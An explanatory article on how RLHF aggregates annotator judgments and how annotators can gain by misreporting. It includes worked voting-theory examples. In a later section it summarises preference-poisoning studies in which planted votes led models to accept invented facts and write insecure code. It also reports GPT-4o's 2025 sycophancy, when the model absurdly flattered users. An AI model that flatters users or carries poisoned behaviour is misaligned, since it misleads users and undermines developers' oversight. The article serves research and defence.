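# Strategyproof Aggregation of Human Feedback: Training AI Models When Annotators May Misreport

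## How human judgments train a model, and why an annotator might misreport

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a standard method of fitting a large language model, the kind of text-generating program behind ChatGPT, to what people want from it. The model first learns to predict text from a huge collection of human writing, and it picks up the harmful and false parts along with the rest. In RLHF, the developer then asks people, called annotators, to judge the model's outputs, and trains the model to produce more of what they favour.

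Annotators disagree, so the developer needs an aggregation rule, a procedure that turns all their reports into one model. Most rules in use treat the reports as truthful. But annotators can sometimes gain by misreporting, which means giving a judgment they don't hold, either to save work or to move the model in a direction they like. An aggregation rule is strategyproof if no annotator can gain by misreporting. Researchers who study such rules draw on social choice theory, which analyses voting, and on mechanism design, the branch of economics that designs rules for self-interested people.

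### One judgment, from click to model

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether a city should cap rents. The model writes two answers. Output A argues for a cap; output B reports what economists have found and takes no side. An annotator reads both and clicks on the better one.

Lambert writes in the online textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that developers usually buy such clicks from a data company, which supplies the annotators and follows long, detailed instructions agreed with the developer. A smaller contract might run for six weeks and cost about $500,000. The annotator often marks a scale running from "A is much better" to "B is much better", though developers have commonly reduced the mark to a plain A or B before training. Chat applications also collect choices from ordinary users, and developers mix in judgments made by other AI models, in proportions that outsiders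 do not know. A comparison shows only which output was preferred, and both may be wrong.

The next step turns choices into scores. The usual tool is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, which assumes that each output $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a reward $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of preferring A to B depends only on the difference:

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,A)-r(x,B))}}$$

When two outputs have equal rewards, an annotator has a 50% chance of picking each one. The chance of picking the higher-reward output is 73% if its reward is greater by 1, and 88% if it is greater by 2. An honest annotator will therefore sometimes pick the lower-reward output, so a single choice can't prove a misreport.

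Fitting the model means finding the rewards that make the recorded clicks most probable. If ten annotators compare A with B and seven choose A, the best fit makes A's reward higher than B's by the natural logarithm of 7/3, about 0.85. In practice, the developer fits a reward model, a neural network that learns from many thousands of comparisons and can score any output to any prompt, including ones no annotator saw. A click about rent caps may therefore change answers about minimum wages.

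Finally the developer trains the language model (the "policy", in the vocabulary of reinforcement learning) to earn a high reward without straying too far from where it started. With the commonest penalty for straying, the ideal result is

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\lambda}$$

where $\pi_0$ is the initial model and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty. Take the ten annotators again, and pretend that A and B are the only possible outputs, that the initial model gave each half the time, and that $\lambda$ is 0.5. The trained model gives output A 84% of the time. Had one of the seven clicked B instead, the figure would be 69%. Some methods, such as Direct Preference Optimization, skip the separate reward model and train the language model on the comparisons directly, but they rest on the same Bradley–Terry assumption.

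Most of the theory adds one more simplification, the linear reward. It describes each output by a list of features $\phi(x,y)$ and each annotator $i$ by a reward parameter $\theta_i$, a list of weights saying how much that annotator values each feature:

$$r_i(x,y) = \langle \theta_i, \phi(x,y)\rangle$$

The angle brackets denote the sum of each weight multiplied by its feature. Let the features be "takes a side" and "number of findings cited", so A is (1, 0) and B is (0, 2). An annotator with weights (1.5, 0.25) scores A at 1.5 and B at 0.5, and picks A 73% of the time. An annotator with weights (−1, 0.5) picks A only 12% of the time.

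Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, call this assumption standard in theoretical work on RLHF. They note that a richer list of features can accommodate a taste that is not linear in the plain attributes of an output. Adding features does not help with unstable tastes, however. *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture that accompanies Lambert's textbook, warns that preferences drift during labelling, depend on framing and can be cyclic when the outputs are complex.

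The linear model is attractive because it summarizes thousands of clicks in one vector, which makes misreporting simple to describe. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, let an annotator with true weights $\theta_i$ choose false weights $\tilde\theta_i$ and click as a person with those weights would. They deliberately exclude annotators who make an honest choice and then flip it, since the flip might only correct random error in the first choice.

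### The effort-saver, the annotator with a stake, and the saboteur

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that annotators may be inattentive, strategic or ideologically motivated. A remedy for one of these problems can be useless against another.

The effort-saver wants the pay without the work. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reported for 404 Media on contractors who were fired for letting AI tools do their judging. One of them said, "I just needed a little boost". Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, give this annotator a utility equal to the value of the pay minus the disutility of the effort, and assume that the company cannot observe the effort. In one version of their model, the annotator judges properly with some probability and otherwise tosses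 a coin. If careful annotators would choose A 90% of the time, annotators who toss a coin on half their tasks choose it 70% of the time, so A still ranks first but its fitted lead falls from 2.2 to 0.85. Copying answers from an AI tool may do more damage than tossing a coin, because the tool's choices are biased.

An annotator who misreports to save effort does not care what the trained model is like, so a better aggregation rule does not change their incentives, but pay does. The suitable tools are gold questions, which are tasks whose answers the buyer already knows, and peer prediction, which bases an annotator's pay on how their report compares with other people's.

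An annotator with a stake in the outcome may work carefully but wants a different model from the one that honest reports would produce. Kleine Buening and colleagues consider annotators who skew their answers so that the model repeats narratives they favour. In *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024), the annotators are groups, such as hospitals in one city or departments of one company, that share the cost of a single model and each want it tuned to their own needs. Such a group can overstate its dislike of some outputs to move the model towards what it wants. The aggregation rule matters a great deal here, because medians, issue-by-issue voting and differential privacy limit what an exaggerated report can achieve, while externality payments charge each group for the loss its report causes the others.

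*Users as Annotators* (2025) points out that research on incentives mostly assumes annotators are contracted professionals. Ordinary users who click on a preferred answer are unpaid, so a company can't influence them by withholding wages. They will also go on using the model that their clicks help to train.

The saboteur wants the model to be bad. Cox also spoke to a contractor who worked on several companies' models and sometimes picked the worst output on purpose, and at other times chose at random without paying attention. Strategyproofness is little protection against a saboteur, because it makes reporting one's true preference the best choice, and the saboteur prefers the worst output.

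Corruption-robust learning fits this case because it ignores annotators' motives and assumes a limit on how much of the data is corrupt. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) assumes an adversary who sees each honest label before deciding whether to flip it and can flip at most $C$ labels. The learning algorithm is given an upper bound on that number in advance. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) assumes that at most a fraction ε of the dataset is corrupt. Such a limit is plausible for a few vandals but much less plausible for annotators with a stake in the outcome, because if exaggerating benefits one of them, it may benefit them all.

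A developer cannot always tell from the labels alone which problem is present, because the random clicks of Cox's saboteur look the same as those of an annotator who isn't paying attention.

### When honesty is the best choice

The theory needs a measure of what an annotator gets out of a report. For an annotator with a stake, that is the utility of the trained model: the average reward, by the annotator's own true weights, of the outputs the model produces. Where money changes hands, Sun and colleagues use value minus payment. A hospital that values the model at 10 and pays 4 has a utility of 6; a misreport that raised the value to 12 and the charge to 7 would leave it with 5. (Wages fit the same formula as negative payments.)

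A rule is strategyproof if honesty does at least as well as any misreport for every annotator, whatever the others report. Write $u_i$ for annotator $i$'s utility and $D_{-i}$ for everyone else's data. Then for every false $\tilde\theta_i$,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[u_i(\theta_i, D_{-i})\right] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}\left[u_i(\tilde\theta_i, D_{-i})\right]$$

where the expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the randomness of the clicks. Majority voting between two fixed outputs is an example, since a vote for the output one likes less can never help the other one win. Economists also call the property dominant-strategy incentive compatibility.

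A weaker condition, ε-strategyproofness, requires only that no annotator can gain more than ε by misreporting. Suppose a developer sets the model's caution to the average of 1,000 annotators' ratings, each between 0 and 1. One annotator can move the average by at most 0.001, so if utility changes no faster than the average does, the rule is 0.001-strategyproof. In *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, An and Du (2026) call the most an annotator could gain by misreporting "regret". Researchers who train neural networks to serve as rules have to estimate regret by searching for profitable misreports, and An and Du caution that a weak search finds too few of them and makes a manipulable rule look safe.

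In a truthful equilibrium, honesty is each annotator's best choice if the others are honest. For example, a scheme might pay two annotators a dollar each whenever their clicks agree. An annotator who likes A, and takes that as a sign that the other probably does too, should expect to earn the most by clicking A if the other is honest. But if the other always clicks the output on the left, the annotator earns the most by doing the same. The guarantee is therefore weaker than strategyproofness, and it can fail when many annotators are careless together.

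Definitions also differ in the period they cover. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) counts an annotator's influence or payment over a whole sequence of tasks, so a misreport that benefits the annotator on one task can still leave them worse off overall.

Social welfare is the sum or average of the annotators' true utilities. A model worth 0.9 to one annotator and 0.1 to another has an average welfare of 0.5, so a compromise worth 0.6 to each has a higher average welfare. Kleine Buening and colleagues use the plain average. Sun and colleagues use a sum weighted by the size of each group, minus the penalty for straying from the initial model. Neither measure includes people who were not asked for feedback. Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that the annotators represent the population the model should serve, which is a strong assumption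 when the annotators are contracted workers.

### What a truthful answer is

All these definitions apply only if there is an honest answer to give. That answer depends on the question, and Coyne (2026) argues in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that developers seldom make clear which question they are asking.

In what Coyne calls the extension model, annotators stand in for the developer in cases the developer has no time to decide. A truthful answer is the annotator's best guess at what the developer would choose. If the instructions favour caution, an annotator who personally prefers the blunt answer would be misreporting by choosing it. Coyne's main example is InstructGPT, a 2022 OpenAI project whose researchers wrote that "we are aligning to our preferences" and counted it against applicants for annotation work if they agreed with the researchers less than 75% of the time.

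Under the evidence model, annotators tell the developer something the developer does not know. For a factual question, such as whether a medication dose is correct, the truthful answer is the annotator's sincere belief. Some factual questions are about the community, such as whether people find a word offensive. An annotator might then honestly report a personal reaction, as one member of a sample, or estimate what most people think. These answers can differ, so the developer needs to specify which it wants. Coyne places Anthropic's 2022 work under this model because the company mostly let its annotators interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit.

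The authority model gives annotators a share in the decision. For example, there may be no correct answer to whether a chatbot should take sides in a political controversy, but a representative group of people can settle the question much as a small legislature would. Annotators answer truthfully when they report their own preferences about how the AI should behave. Coyne concedes that a lone annotator has no such authority. The group has it because its members are a random or representative selection and because the developer consents.

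The mechanisms in this field do not suit all three models equally. A strategyproof rule gives annotators with a stake in the outcome a reason to reveal their own preferences. The authority model calls for those preferences, but a developer who wants annotators to extend its own judgments would be collecting the wrong information, however sincerely they reported it. Checks on effort fit the extension model better. Coyne treats gold questions as a mark of that model, and would use neither gold questions nor agreement between annotators where the annotators' own preferences count. A gold question about rent caps, for example, would penalize annotators who sincerely disagreed with the set answer as well as those who made no effort.

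Vague instructions make this worse. InstructGPT's annotators had to ensure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". Coyne observes that such wording leaves people unsure whose standard to apply. Two honest annotators may then disagree because they answered different questions. Coyne proposes splitting the work by subject, with separate instructions and aggregation for each of style, factual accuracy, offensiveness and political controversy.

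Splitting the work will not help with an annotator who has no settled view. *Aggregation*, a chapter of a Stanford textbook, lists habit, fatigue and context among the reasons a choice may not reveal a preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that many annotators make up an answer on the spot, especially on questions of value. Across two RLHF datasets, they found that removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. The true weights $\theta_i$ in the definitions may not exist for such annotators. Some of the inconsistency could come from annotators saving effort, but the errors leaned in particular directions, which random answers would not produce.

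## How one annotator can steer the trained model

Misreporting to steer a model only makes sense for annotators who know what they want. An example with two people who have clear and stable preferences is enough to show how misreporting can benefit the person who does it.

### Two annotators and two outputs

Kleine Buening and colleagues build their example on Pessimistic Social Welfare, a rule that Zhong and colleagues proposed in 2024. The rule fits a separate reward parameter to each annotator's clicks, adds up the rewards and trains the model to give the output with the highest total. (The pessimism is a precaution for thin data, and it stops mattering once every annotator has clicked often enough.)

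Let the first feature of an output be technical detail and the second plain wording. Annotator 1 cares only about detail and has true weights (1, 0). Annotator 2 cares only about plain wording and has true weights (0, 1). Output a has features (1/2, 1/2), and output b has features (3/4, 0). If both annotators are honest, a beats b by 1 to 3/4. Annotator 1 prefers b and can get it by reporting (1, −1), pretending to dislike plain wording as much as they like detail.

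| Output | Annotator 1, honest | Annotator 2, honest | Total | Annotator 1, false report | New total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| b | 3/4 | 0 | 3/4 | 3/4 | 3/4 |

Annotator 1's true utility rises from 1/2 to 3/4. Annotator 2's falls from 1/2 to zero, and the average falls from 1/2 to 3/8.

A developer would struggle to detect this from the annotator's choices, because many honest people would produce similar ones. Under the Bradley–Terry model, an honest Annotator 1 picks b over a 56% of the time. Someone with weights (1, −1) picks b 68% of the time, and any rate above 62% is enough to make b win.

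Annotator 2 can retaliate by reporting (0, 2), which puts *a* back in front until Annotator 1 responds with (1, −2). The model may end up where honest reports would have put it, but by then the developer can learn very little from the fitted weights about what either annotator wants.

Lying can also backfire. Suppose there is also an output c, with a little detail and very unclear prose, whose features are (1/4, −1), and suppose Annotator 2 cares about neither feature. Honest reports would then select b. Annotator 1's false report gives c a total of 5/4, so c is selected instead, and Annotator 1 gets 1/4 rather than 3/4. This kind of exaggeration is safe only for an annotator who has a fair idea of what the others will report.

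An annotator can also exploit a rule designed to protect the worst-off annotator. MaxMin-RLHF, which Chakraborty and colleagues introduced in 2024, picks the model that maximizes the utility of the least satisfied annotator. In an example with the same outputs a and b, Annotator 1 still has weights (1, 0), but Annotator 2 now has weights (1/2, 1/2). Output a is worth 1/2 to each annotator, while b is worth 3/4 to Annotator 1 and 3/8 to Annotator 2, so the rule selects a. If Annotator 1 again reports (1, −1), a appears to be worth nothing to them. The lowest reported utility is then 0 under a and 3/8 under b, so the rule switches to b, and Annotator 1's true utility rises from 1/2 to 3/4.

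The complete switch happens only if the model must always give the same output. If the rule can mix the two outputs, the same lie makes the model give b four times in seven, which is worth about 0.64 to Annotator 1. That is still more than 1/2, and a larger exaggeration would raise the value further.

Ordinary RLHF pools all annotators' feedback instead of fitting separate weights to each person. Kleine Buening and colleagues cite Siththaranjan and colleagues, who found that pooling implicitly acts like the Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how many others it beats on each ballot. Voters can manipulate the Borda count too, so pooling doesn't prevent manipulation.

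### Exaggerating on a feature nobody values

In the two-annotator example, a quarter of the welfare is lost. Kleine Buening and colleagues also construct a case in which a single annotator destroys nearly all the welfare, no matter how many annotators there are.

An example with eleven annotators and three features (accuracy, British spelling and emoji) illustrates the paper's construction. Ten annotators value only accuracy and the eleventh values only British spelling, each with weight 1. Output a is accurate, with features (0.9999, 0, 0). Output b is inaccurate, has a trace of British spelling and is full of emoji, with features (0, 0.01, 0.99995). If everyone reports honestly, a wins by 9.999 to 0.01.

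The eleventh annotator now reports (0, 0, 10), giving emoji ten times the weight anyone gives accuracy. The reported total for b rises to 9.9995, just above a's, so b wins. True total welfare drops from 9.999 to 0.01, and the liar gains only that 0.01. Exaggerating the preference for British spelling wouldn't have worked, because b contains so little of it that even a weight of 10 would add only 0.1. Exaggerating the weight on emoji works because b has a lot of them and a has none.

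The lie succeeds because the Bradley–Terry model uses only annotators' clicks, so it estimates how strongly they feel from how consistently they choose. An annotator who values accuracy with weight 1 picks a over b about 73% of the time, while someone with weight 10 on emoji picks b almost every time. An annotator who never wavered would get infinite weights, so the developer has to cap them.

A tight limit would block this particular attack. If the rule shrank everyone's weights to length 1, the emoji lover could add only about 1 to b's total, against almost 10 for a. But the limit would also give a person who really cares ten times as much no more say than anyone else. And it would not stop smaller manipulations, such as the one in the two-annotator example. Shrunk to length 1, the false report (1, −1) becomes roughly (0.71, −0.71), and b still wins by 0.53 to 0.50. The near-total loss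 is best read as a warning about rules that let one person claim a far stronger preference than everyone else's, rather than as an estimate of the usual damage.

### Why a penalty for straying does not remove the incentive

These examples leave out the penalty that keeps a model close to its starting point. One might hope that this penalty makes lying pointless by limiting how far any annotator can move the model.

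Sun and colleagues show that the hope is mistaken for rules that maximize the groups' total utility minus such a penalty. Their model limits how strongly a group can express itself. In one version, each group rates every output between 0 and 1 and must give its favourite exactly 1. In the other, its ratings must add up to 1. Their first theorem is that, without payments, a group that gives every output some positive value and does not value them all equally always has a false report that leaves it strictly better off, whatever the others report. The group understates the value of its least favourite output and, where the ratings must add up to 1, raises its favourite's rating to match.

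Suppose two hospitals of equal size share a model with two possible outputs, A and B. The initial model gives each output half the time, and the penalty strength λ is 0.5. Hospital 1 values A at 1 and B at 0.6, while Hospital 2 values A at 0.5 and B at 1. With the most common penalty, the trained model follows the formula from the rent-cap example, with the sum of the two hospitals' ratings as the reward.

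With honest reports, the totals are 1.5 for A and 1.6 for B, so the model produces A 45% of the time and Hospital 1's utility is 0.78. If Hospital 1 falsely claims that B is worthless, the total for B falls to 1.0 and the model produces A 73% of the time. Hospital 1's true utility rises to 0.89, while Hospital 2's falls from 0.77 to 0.63.

The penalty lets an annotator gain from even a small lie. In the two-annotator example, Annotator 1 had to exaggerate past a threshold before anything changed. With the penalty, the output probabilities shift smoothly, so Hospital 1 gains (from 0.78 to 0.80) by rating B at 0.5 instead of 0.6. A heavier penalty reduces the gain from lying but doesn't eliminate it. With λ at 5, Hospital 1 gains only about 0.01 by calling B worthless, but the model also barely responds to honest feedback.

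Hospital 1 doesn't need to know anything about Hospital 2 to do this. That makes the result more worrying than the earlier examples, where a lie could backfire.

A group that already rates its least favourite output at zero can't go any lower. Sun and colleagues' second theorem deals with this case, and the group's room for manoeuvre lies in the outputs it ranks in the middle. Their general test is complicated, but for the commonest penalty it reduces to the sign of

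$$t(z) = \frac{r_i(z) - \bar r_i}{\lambda}$$

where $r_i(z)$ is the group's true value for output $z$ and $\bar r_i$ is its average value for what the trained model produces. If the rating of the favourite is fixed at 1, the group gains by slightly overstating a middling output that is better than its average and understating one that is worse. Take a group that values three outputs at 1, 0.3 and 0, and suppose that honest reports would make the model give each a third of the time. The group's average is 0.43, so the middle output is below it. With λ again at 0.5, rating that output at 0 raises the group's utility to about 0.46.

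Honest rating is a group's best strategy only in special cases, such as when the group is indifferent between all outputs, or when it rates just two outputs and already puts them at 1 and 0. (Even that second group might gain by overstating its size.) Sun and colleagues conclude that these rules need payments to make honesty worthwhile. Their theorems don't establish how much a group will usually gain by misreporting, and they assume that it submits a complete set of ratings. An annotator who can only choose between pairs of outputs has less precise control over the trained model.

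### Votes and poisoned data in real models

Researchers who test manipulation on real language models mostly study attackers, and call the method preference poisoning. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) ran the experiment closest to an ordinary annotator's position. In *LLM Hypnosis*, they simulated a user who could write prompts and vote on the model's answers, but could not write the answers or control the training. They mixed this user's votes with ordinary feedback, usually 200 poisoned examples in a training set of 2,000, and trained open models of about 7 billion parameters. Then they questioned the trained model without the simulated user's prompts, as any other user might.

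One aim of the attack was to make the model believe in an invented animal. When asked to choose between a true and a false statement about the animal, the model chose the false one 5% of the time before the attack and 51% or 65% of the time afterwards, depending on the version of the attack. For made-up financial news, the figure rose from 34% to 81%. In open-ended programming tasks, the attacked model wrote code with a particular security flaw 60% of the time. Scores on a general knowledge test hardly changed, so a developer who checked only those scores would not have noticed the attack.

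Adding more ordinary feedback did little to dilute the attack. With 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the fake financial news 73% of the time. Hillel and colleagues suspect that this is because the poisoned votes all favor the same change, while the rest of the feedback concerns other things and so doesn't counteract them. If they are right, a large volume of feedback offers less protection than one might expect. Averaging 1,000 ratings dilutes one annotator's influence because all 1,000 people rate the same thing, but on most narrow questions a chatbot might face, one determined person could be the only voter.

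The attack had clear weaknesses, though. When the researchers asked open questions about the invented animal or the fake news, rather than two-choice ones, the model mostly went back to what it had learned before. Even when 5,000 of the 10,000 examples were poisoned, it gave the false content in only 16% of its answers. The main results also come from a training method that learns from single up or down votes. Under Direct Preference Optimization, which learns from pairs, the effect was about 11% on two-choice questions and 5% on open ones. Hillel and colleagues call this comparable, which seems to overstate the similarity. They also could not test the safeguards of commercial systems, where a company might well notice hundreds of odd votes from one account.

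Earlier work gave the attacker more power. In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) added their own comparisons to two public datasets, where they made up roughly 1% of one and 5% of the other. They wanted the model to keep mentioning a chosen name, such as Coca Cola or Pfizer, in a favourable or unfavourable light. The poisoned reward models preferred the planted text to good ordinary answers 80% to 95% of the time, but clean reward models already did so 22% of the time on one dataset and 65% on the other. After three rounds of further training, the attack had worked in 18 of 24 cases. The standard was fairly modest, since an attack counted as a success if at least 10% of answers contained the wanted mention and the share was growing. In most of the favourable cases, nearly every answer contained it. Unfavourable mentions were harder to produce.

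The models and the set-up both limit what this finding can support. The largest model had 11 billion parameters and belonged to the older FLAN-T5 family. More importantly, the attacker wrote the answers as well as judging them, and the language model was also trained to imitate the planted answers. Hired annotators rarely have this much control. When Baumgärtner and colleagues used a clean reward model to choose among the poisoned model's answers, it selected few answers with planted mentions until those had become the majority.

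Newer models can still be poisoned. In *DPOison-VL* (2026), an attack on a small model that handles images and text succeeded about 80% of the time on one task. With 8% of the data poisoned, the effect persisted through further training. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) considers an attacker who can only flip the choices in a fixed dataset, which is much closer to what a hired annotator can do. This is harder than attacking by changing numerical rewards, because a flipped choice affects the trained model less directly and less predictably.

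The effect of false reports depends heavily on their direction. Random flips rarely overturn a majority until about half the choices are wrong. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, found that with half the labels corrupted, choosing answers by the reward model was no better than choosing them at random, even though the reward model's own scores kept rising. A few hundred false reports that all agree can cause much more specific damage. Neither kind of damage necessarily shows up in the figures a developer usually watches.

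### Annotators with milder aims

Annotators with a stake might want the model to favor rent caps slightly more, or to sound more like their own profession. Most have no interest in teaching it about invented animals, so the poisoning experiments are only indirect evidence about them, and that evidence is mixed.

The milder aim, getting more of a tone or opinion that the model already produces, is easier in one respect because the model doesn't have to learn anything new. Hillel and colleagues had far more success with insecure code than with open questions about invented facts, and they attribute this to the fact that the model could already write the flawed code and only had to be trained to favour it. Most of the annotator's clicks would also be sincere, so they would look like honest feedback.

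The simulated user could choose the subject and vote on it repeatedly, whereas hired annotators usually judge what the developer sends them, and a popular subject like rent caps also attracts people with other views. One person's slight exaggeration on such a subject probably achieves very little. The larger danger is many people exaggerating in the same direction. Sun and colleagues' first theorem gives a reason to expect this, since each person gains a little by exaggerating, without coordinating with the others or even knowing what they want. No experiment described here measures how often annotators do this.

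There is even less evidence from deployed systems. Cox's saboteur worked on commercial models, but the effect of those clicks on the models is unknown. There is no publicly known case of one annotator with a stake in the outcome steering a deployed model by misreporting.

The closest example involves honest votes. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and it began to flatter users absurdly. Tangermann reported in *OpenAI Says It's Identified Why ChatGPT Became a Groveling Sycophant* that one user complained it had praised a remark as "deep as hell". OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy* explained that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, and that this and several other changes may together have made the model sycophantic. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company's first statement, blamed too much reliance on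 short-term feedback. OpenAI also looks at votes when it tests a candidate model on a small number of users, so the same preference for flattery could influence both training and the decision to release. The people who voted for the flattering answers presumably liked them at the time, but their votes still helped change the model for everyone else, through the same channel a strategic voter would use.

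## What strategyproofness costs in social welfare

A strategyproof aggregation rule ensures that no annotator can gain by lying. One such rule trains the model on a single annotator's judgments and discards the rest. That annotator does best by being honest, and the others cannot affect the result. When preferences can take any form and no money changes hands, other strategyproof rules can guarantee little more social welfare than this one. The reason goes back to a 1970s theorem about elections.

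### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

Some voting rules collect a ranking without ties from every voter and pick one winner without using chance. If voters may submit any such ranking, at least three outcomes can win, and no voter can ever gain by misreporting, then the rule is a dictatorship, meaning that the same voter's favourite among the outcomes that can win always wins. Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, proved this for all voting without chance, and Mark Satterthwaite proved it independently two years later.

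Kenneth Arrow had already shown that no rule meeting a few mild conditions can combine individual rankings into a collective ranking. Demuynck (2026) notes in *Gibbard Satterthwaite theorem* that a group often needs only a winner, but the theorem shows that choosing only a winner does not avoid the problem when there are at least three possible winners.

Majority voting is strategyproof with two outcomes, but with three, annotators can gain by misreporting when the answer with the most first places wins. Suppose nine annotators choose between an answer in favour of rent caps (A), a neutral one (B) and one against (C). Four rank A first, three rank B first, and two rank C first and B second. If all nine report truthfully, A wins. But if the two who favour C rank B first instead, B wins by five to four, which they prefer to A winning.

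The general proof first shows that if $x$ wins under a strategyproof rule, it still wins after one voter rearranges their ballot without moving anything from below $x$ to above it. Suppose $y$ won instead. If $y$ was above $x$ on the old ballot, a voter who really held the old ranking would gain by submitting the new one. If $y$ was below $x$, it still is, and a voter who really held the new ranking would gain by submitting the old one. It follows that any outcome that can win at all wins when everyone ranks it first.

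Now suppose everyone ranks A first and B last, so that A wins, and move B to the top of the ballots one voter at a time. B wins once every ballot has changed, so the winner must switch from A to B at some voter, the pivot. Using a third outcome, C, one can rearrange the ballots so that everyone except the pivot ranks A last, while everyone ranks C above B. B can't win, because everyone prefers C to it, and stubbornness rules out all the other outcomes except A. So A wins with the pivot's support alone, and therefore wins whenever the pivot ranks it first. The same reasoning gives every other outcome a pivot, and these must all be the same person, since two people with different favourites couldn't both have their favourite win.

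Annotators usually click on outputs instead of ranking them, but the result also holds for other kinds of ballot. Gibbard derived it from a more general theorem about games, which covers any procedure that doesn't involve chance. Electowiki's *Gibbard's theorem* gives the example of voters who grade the candidates.

### Gibbard's theorem on chance

A language model may answer the same prompt differently each time, so the theory must also cover rules that assign probabilities to outcomes. Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, calls such a rule unilateral if only one voter can affect the result, and duple if only two fixed outcomes can win. Every strategyproof rule that turns rankings into probabilities is a lottery over unilateral and duple rules, with odds that do not depend on the votes.

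For example, a developer could draw two outputs at random and hold a majority vote between them, or draw an annotator at random and use that person's favourite. If the rule must also never pick an output when all annotators prefer the same alternative, only the second method, called random dictatorship, remains.

The blog post *Stating the probabilistic Gibbard-Sattherthwaite Theorem* (2013) explains that a ballot is honest if it ranks the outcomes in the order of the voter's utilities, and that under strategyproofness a dishonest ballot must never bring a higher expected utility. This condition is demanding here because a ranking of A, B, C does not reveal whether the voter would rather have B for certain or a coin toss between A and C. Honesty has to be the best choice for every set of utilities that fits the ranking.

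### Turning an election into a training problem

Kleine Buening and colleagues use these theorems to prove a limit on what any strategyproof form of RLHF can achieve. With $k$ annotators, the worst-case loss of welfare is at least $(k-1)/k$ (Theorem 3.5). Corollary 3.6 restates this limit as a ratio, with the trained model achieving at most $1/k$ of the best possible welfare in the worst case. In their March 2025 draft, they prove the limit by assuming that some strategyproof learner does better and using it to construct a voting rule that the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem rules out.

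Start with an election that has $k$ voters and $m$ outcomes. Each voter becomes an annotator, each outcome becomes an output, and there is only one prompt. Every output gets a feature of its own, so an annotator's weight on that feature is simply the reward for that output. The rewards follow from the ranking, with δ standing for a very small positive number:

$$r_i(y)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } y \text{ is in first place}\\ 1-\delta & \text{if } y \text{ is in second place}\\ \delta\,(m-j) & \text{if } y \text{ is in place } j\geq 3\end{cases}$$

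An annotator's top two outputs are thus worth almost the same, and all the others are worth almost nothing. (In some plain-text copies of the draft, the bullets of a list look like minus signs in front of the second and third values. There is no sign error: a real minus sign would put the lower places in reverse order.)

Suppose the learner has unlimited clicks from these annotators, and the voting rule picks the learner's output. If a voter could gain by submitting a false ranking, the corresponding annotator could gain by clicking as if they had the rewards that match that ranking. Because the learner is strategyproof, the voting rule must be too.

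The next step is to show that at least three outputs can win. When all annotators share the same ranking, the learner has to pick one of their top two, because any other choice would lose nearly all the welfare. A learner that could only pick A or B would fail when everyone ranked C and D highest. This step needs at least four outputs, so the draft's "$k \geq 4$" should be $m \geq 4$, since $k$ is the number of annotators.

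By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, the voting rule is now a dictatorship, so we need an election in which the dictator's choice greatly lowers social welfare. Take ten annotators, four outputs and δ = 0.01. Annotator 1 is the dictator and ranks the outputs A, B, C, D. The other nine rank them B, C, D, A.

| Output | Reward to Annotator 1 | Reward to each of the other nine | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
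| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.99 | 1 | 9.99 | 0.999 |
| C | 0.01 | 0.99 | 8.92 | 0.892 |
| D | 0 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.009 |

The model gives A, which achieves social welfare of 1 out of a possible 9.99. As δ shrinks, this share of the possible welfare approaches 1/10, and with $k$ annotators it approaches $1/k$.

The draft measures welfare inconsistently. Its definitions use the average reward and treat the loss as a difference, while its proof sums the rewards and treats the loss as a fraction of the optimum. The mismatch is harmless in this election because the difference between the averages is 0.899 and the fractional loss is just under 0.900. Both approach 0.9 because the best average approaches 1. The fractional loss is the better figure to remember, though, since doubling every reward would double the difference but leave the fractional loss unchanged.

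The bound is also tight if all rewards lie between 0 and 1 and each annotator's favourite output is worth 1 to them. If the developer always follows one fixed annotator, that annotator gets 1 and nobody gets less than 0, so the total is at least 1. No output can have a total above $k$, so the model always achieves at least $1/k$ of the optimum. In the worst case, therefore, no deterministic strategyproof rule does better than following a single annotator.

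The condition on favourites is necessary. In the earlier example with British spelling and emoji, following the eleventh annotator would produce a total of 0.01 out of a possible 9.999, because even that annotator's favourite output is worth only 0.01 to them.

### Whether the bound survives chance

For learners that choose at random, Kleine Buening and colleagues use a different election, in which each annotator has a private favourite and all of them rank the same compromise second. With ten annotators, the compromise has a total welfare of almost 10, and each private favourite has a total of about 1. A dictator never picks the compromise. A duple rule can cover only two outputs, so if there are hundreds of possible compromises, at least one will hardly ever be chosen. When everyone ranks that compromise second, the model achieves only about a tenth of the optimal welfare.

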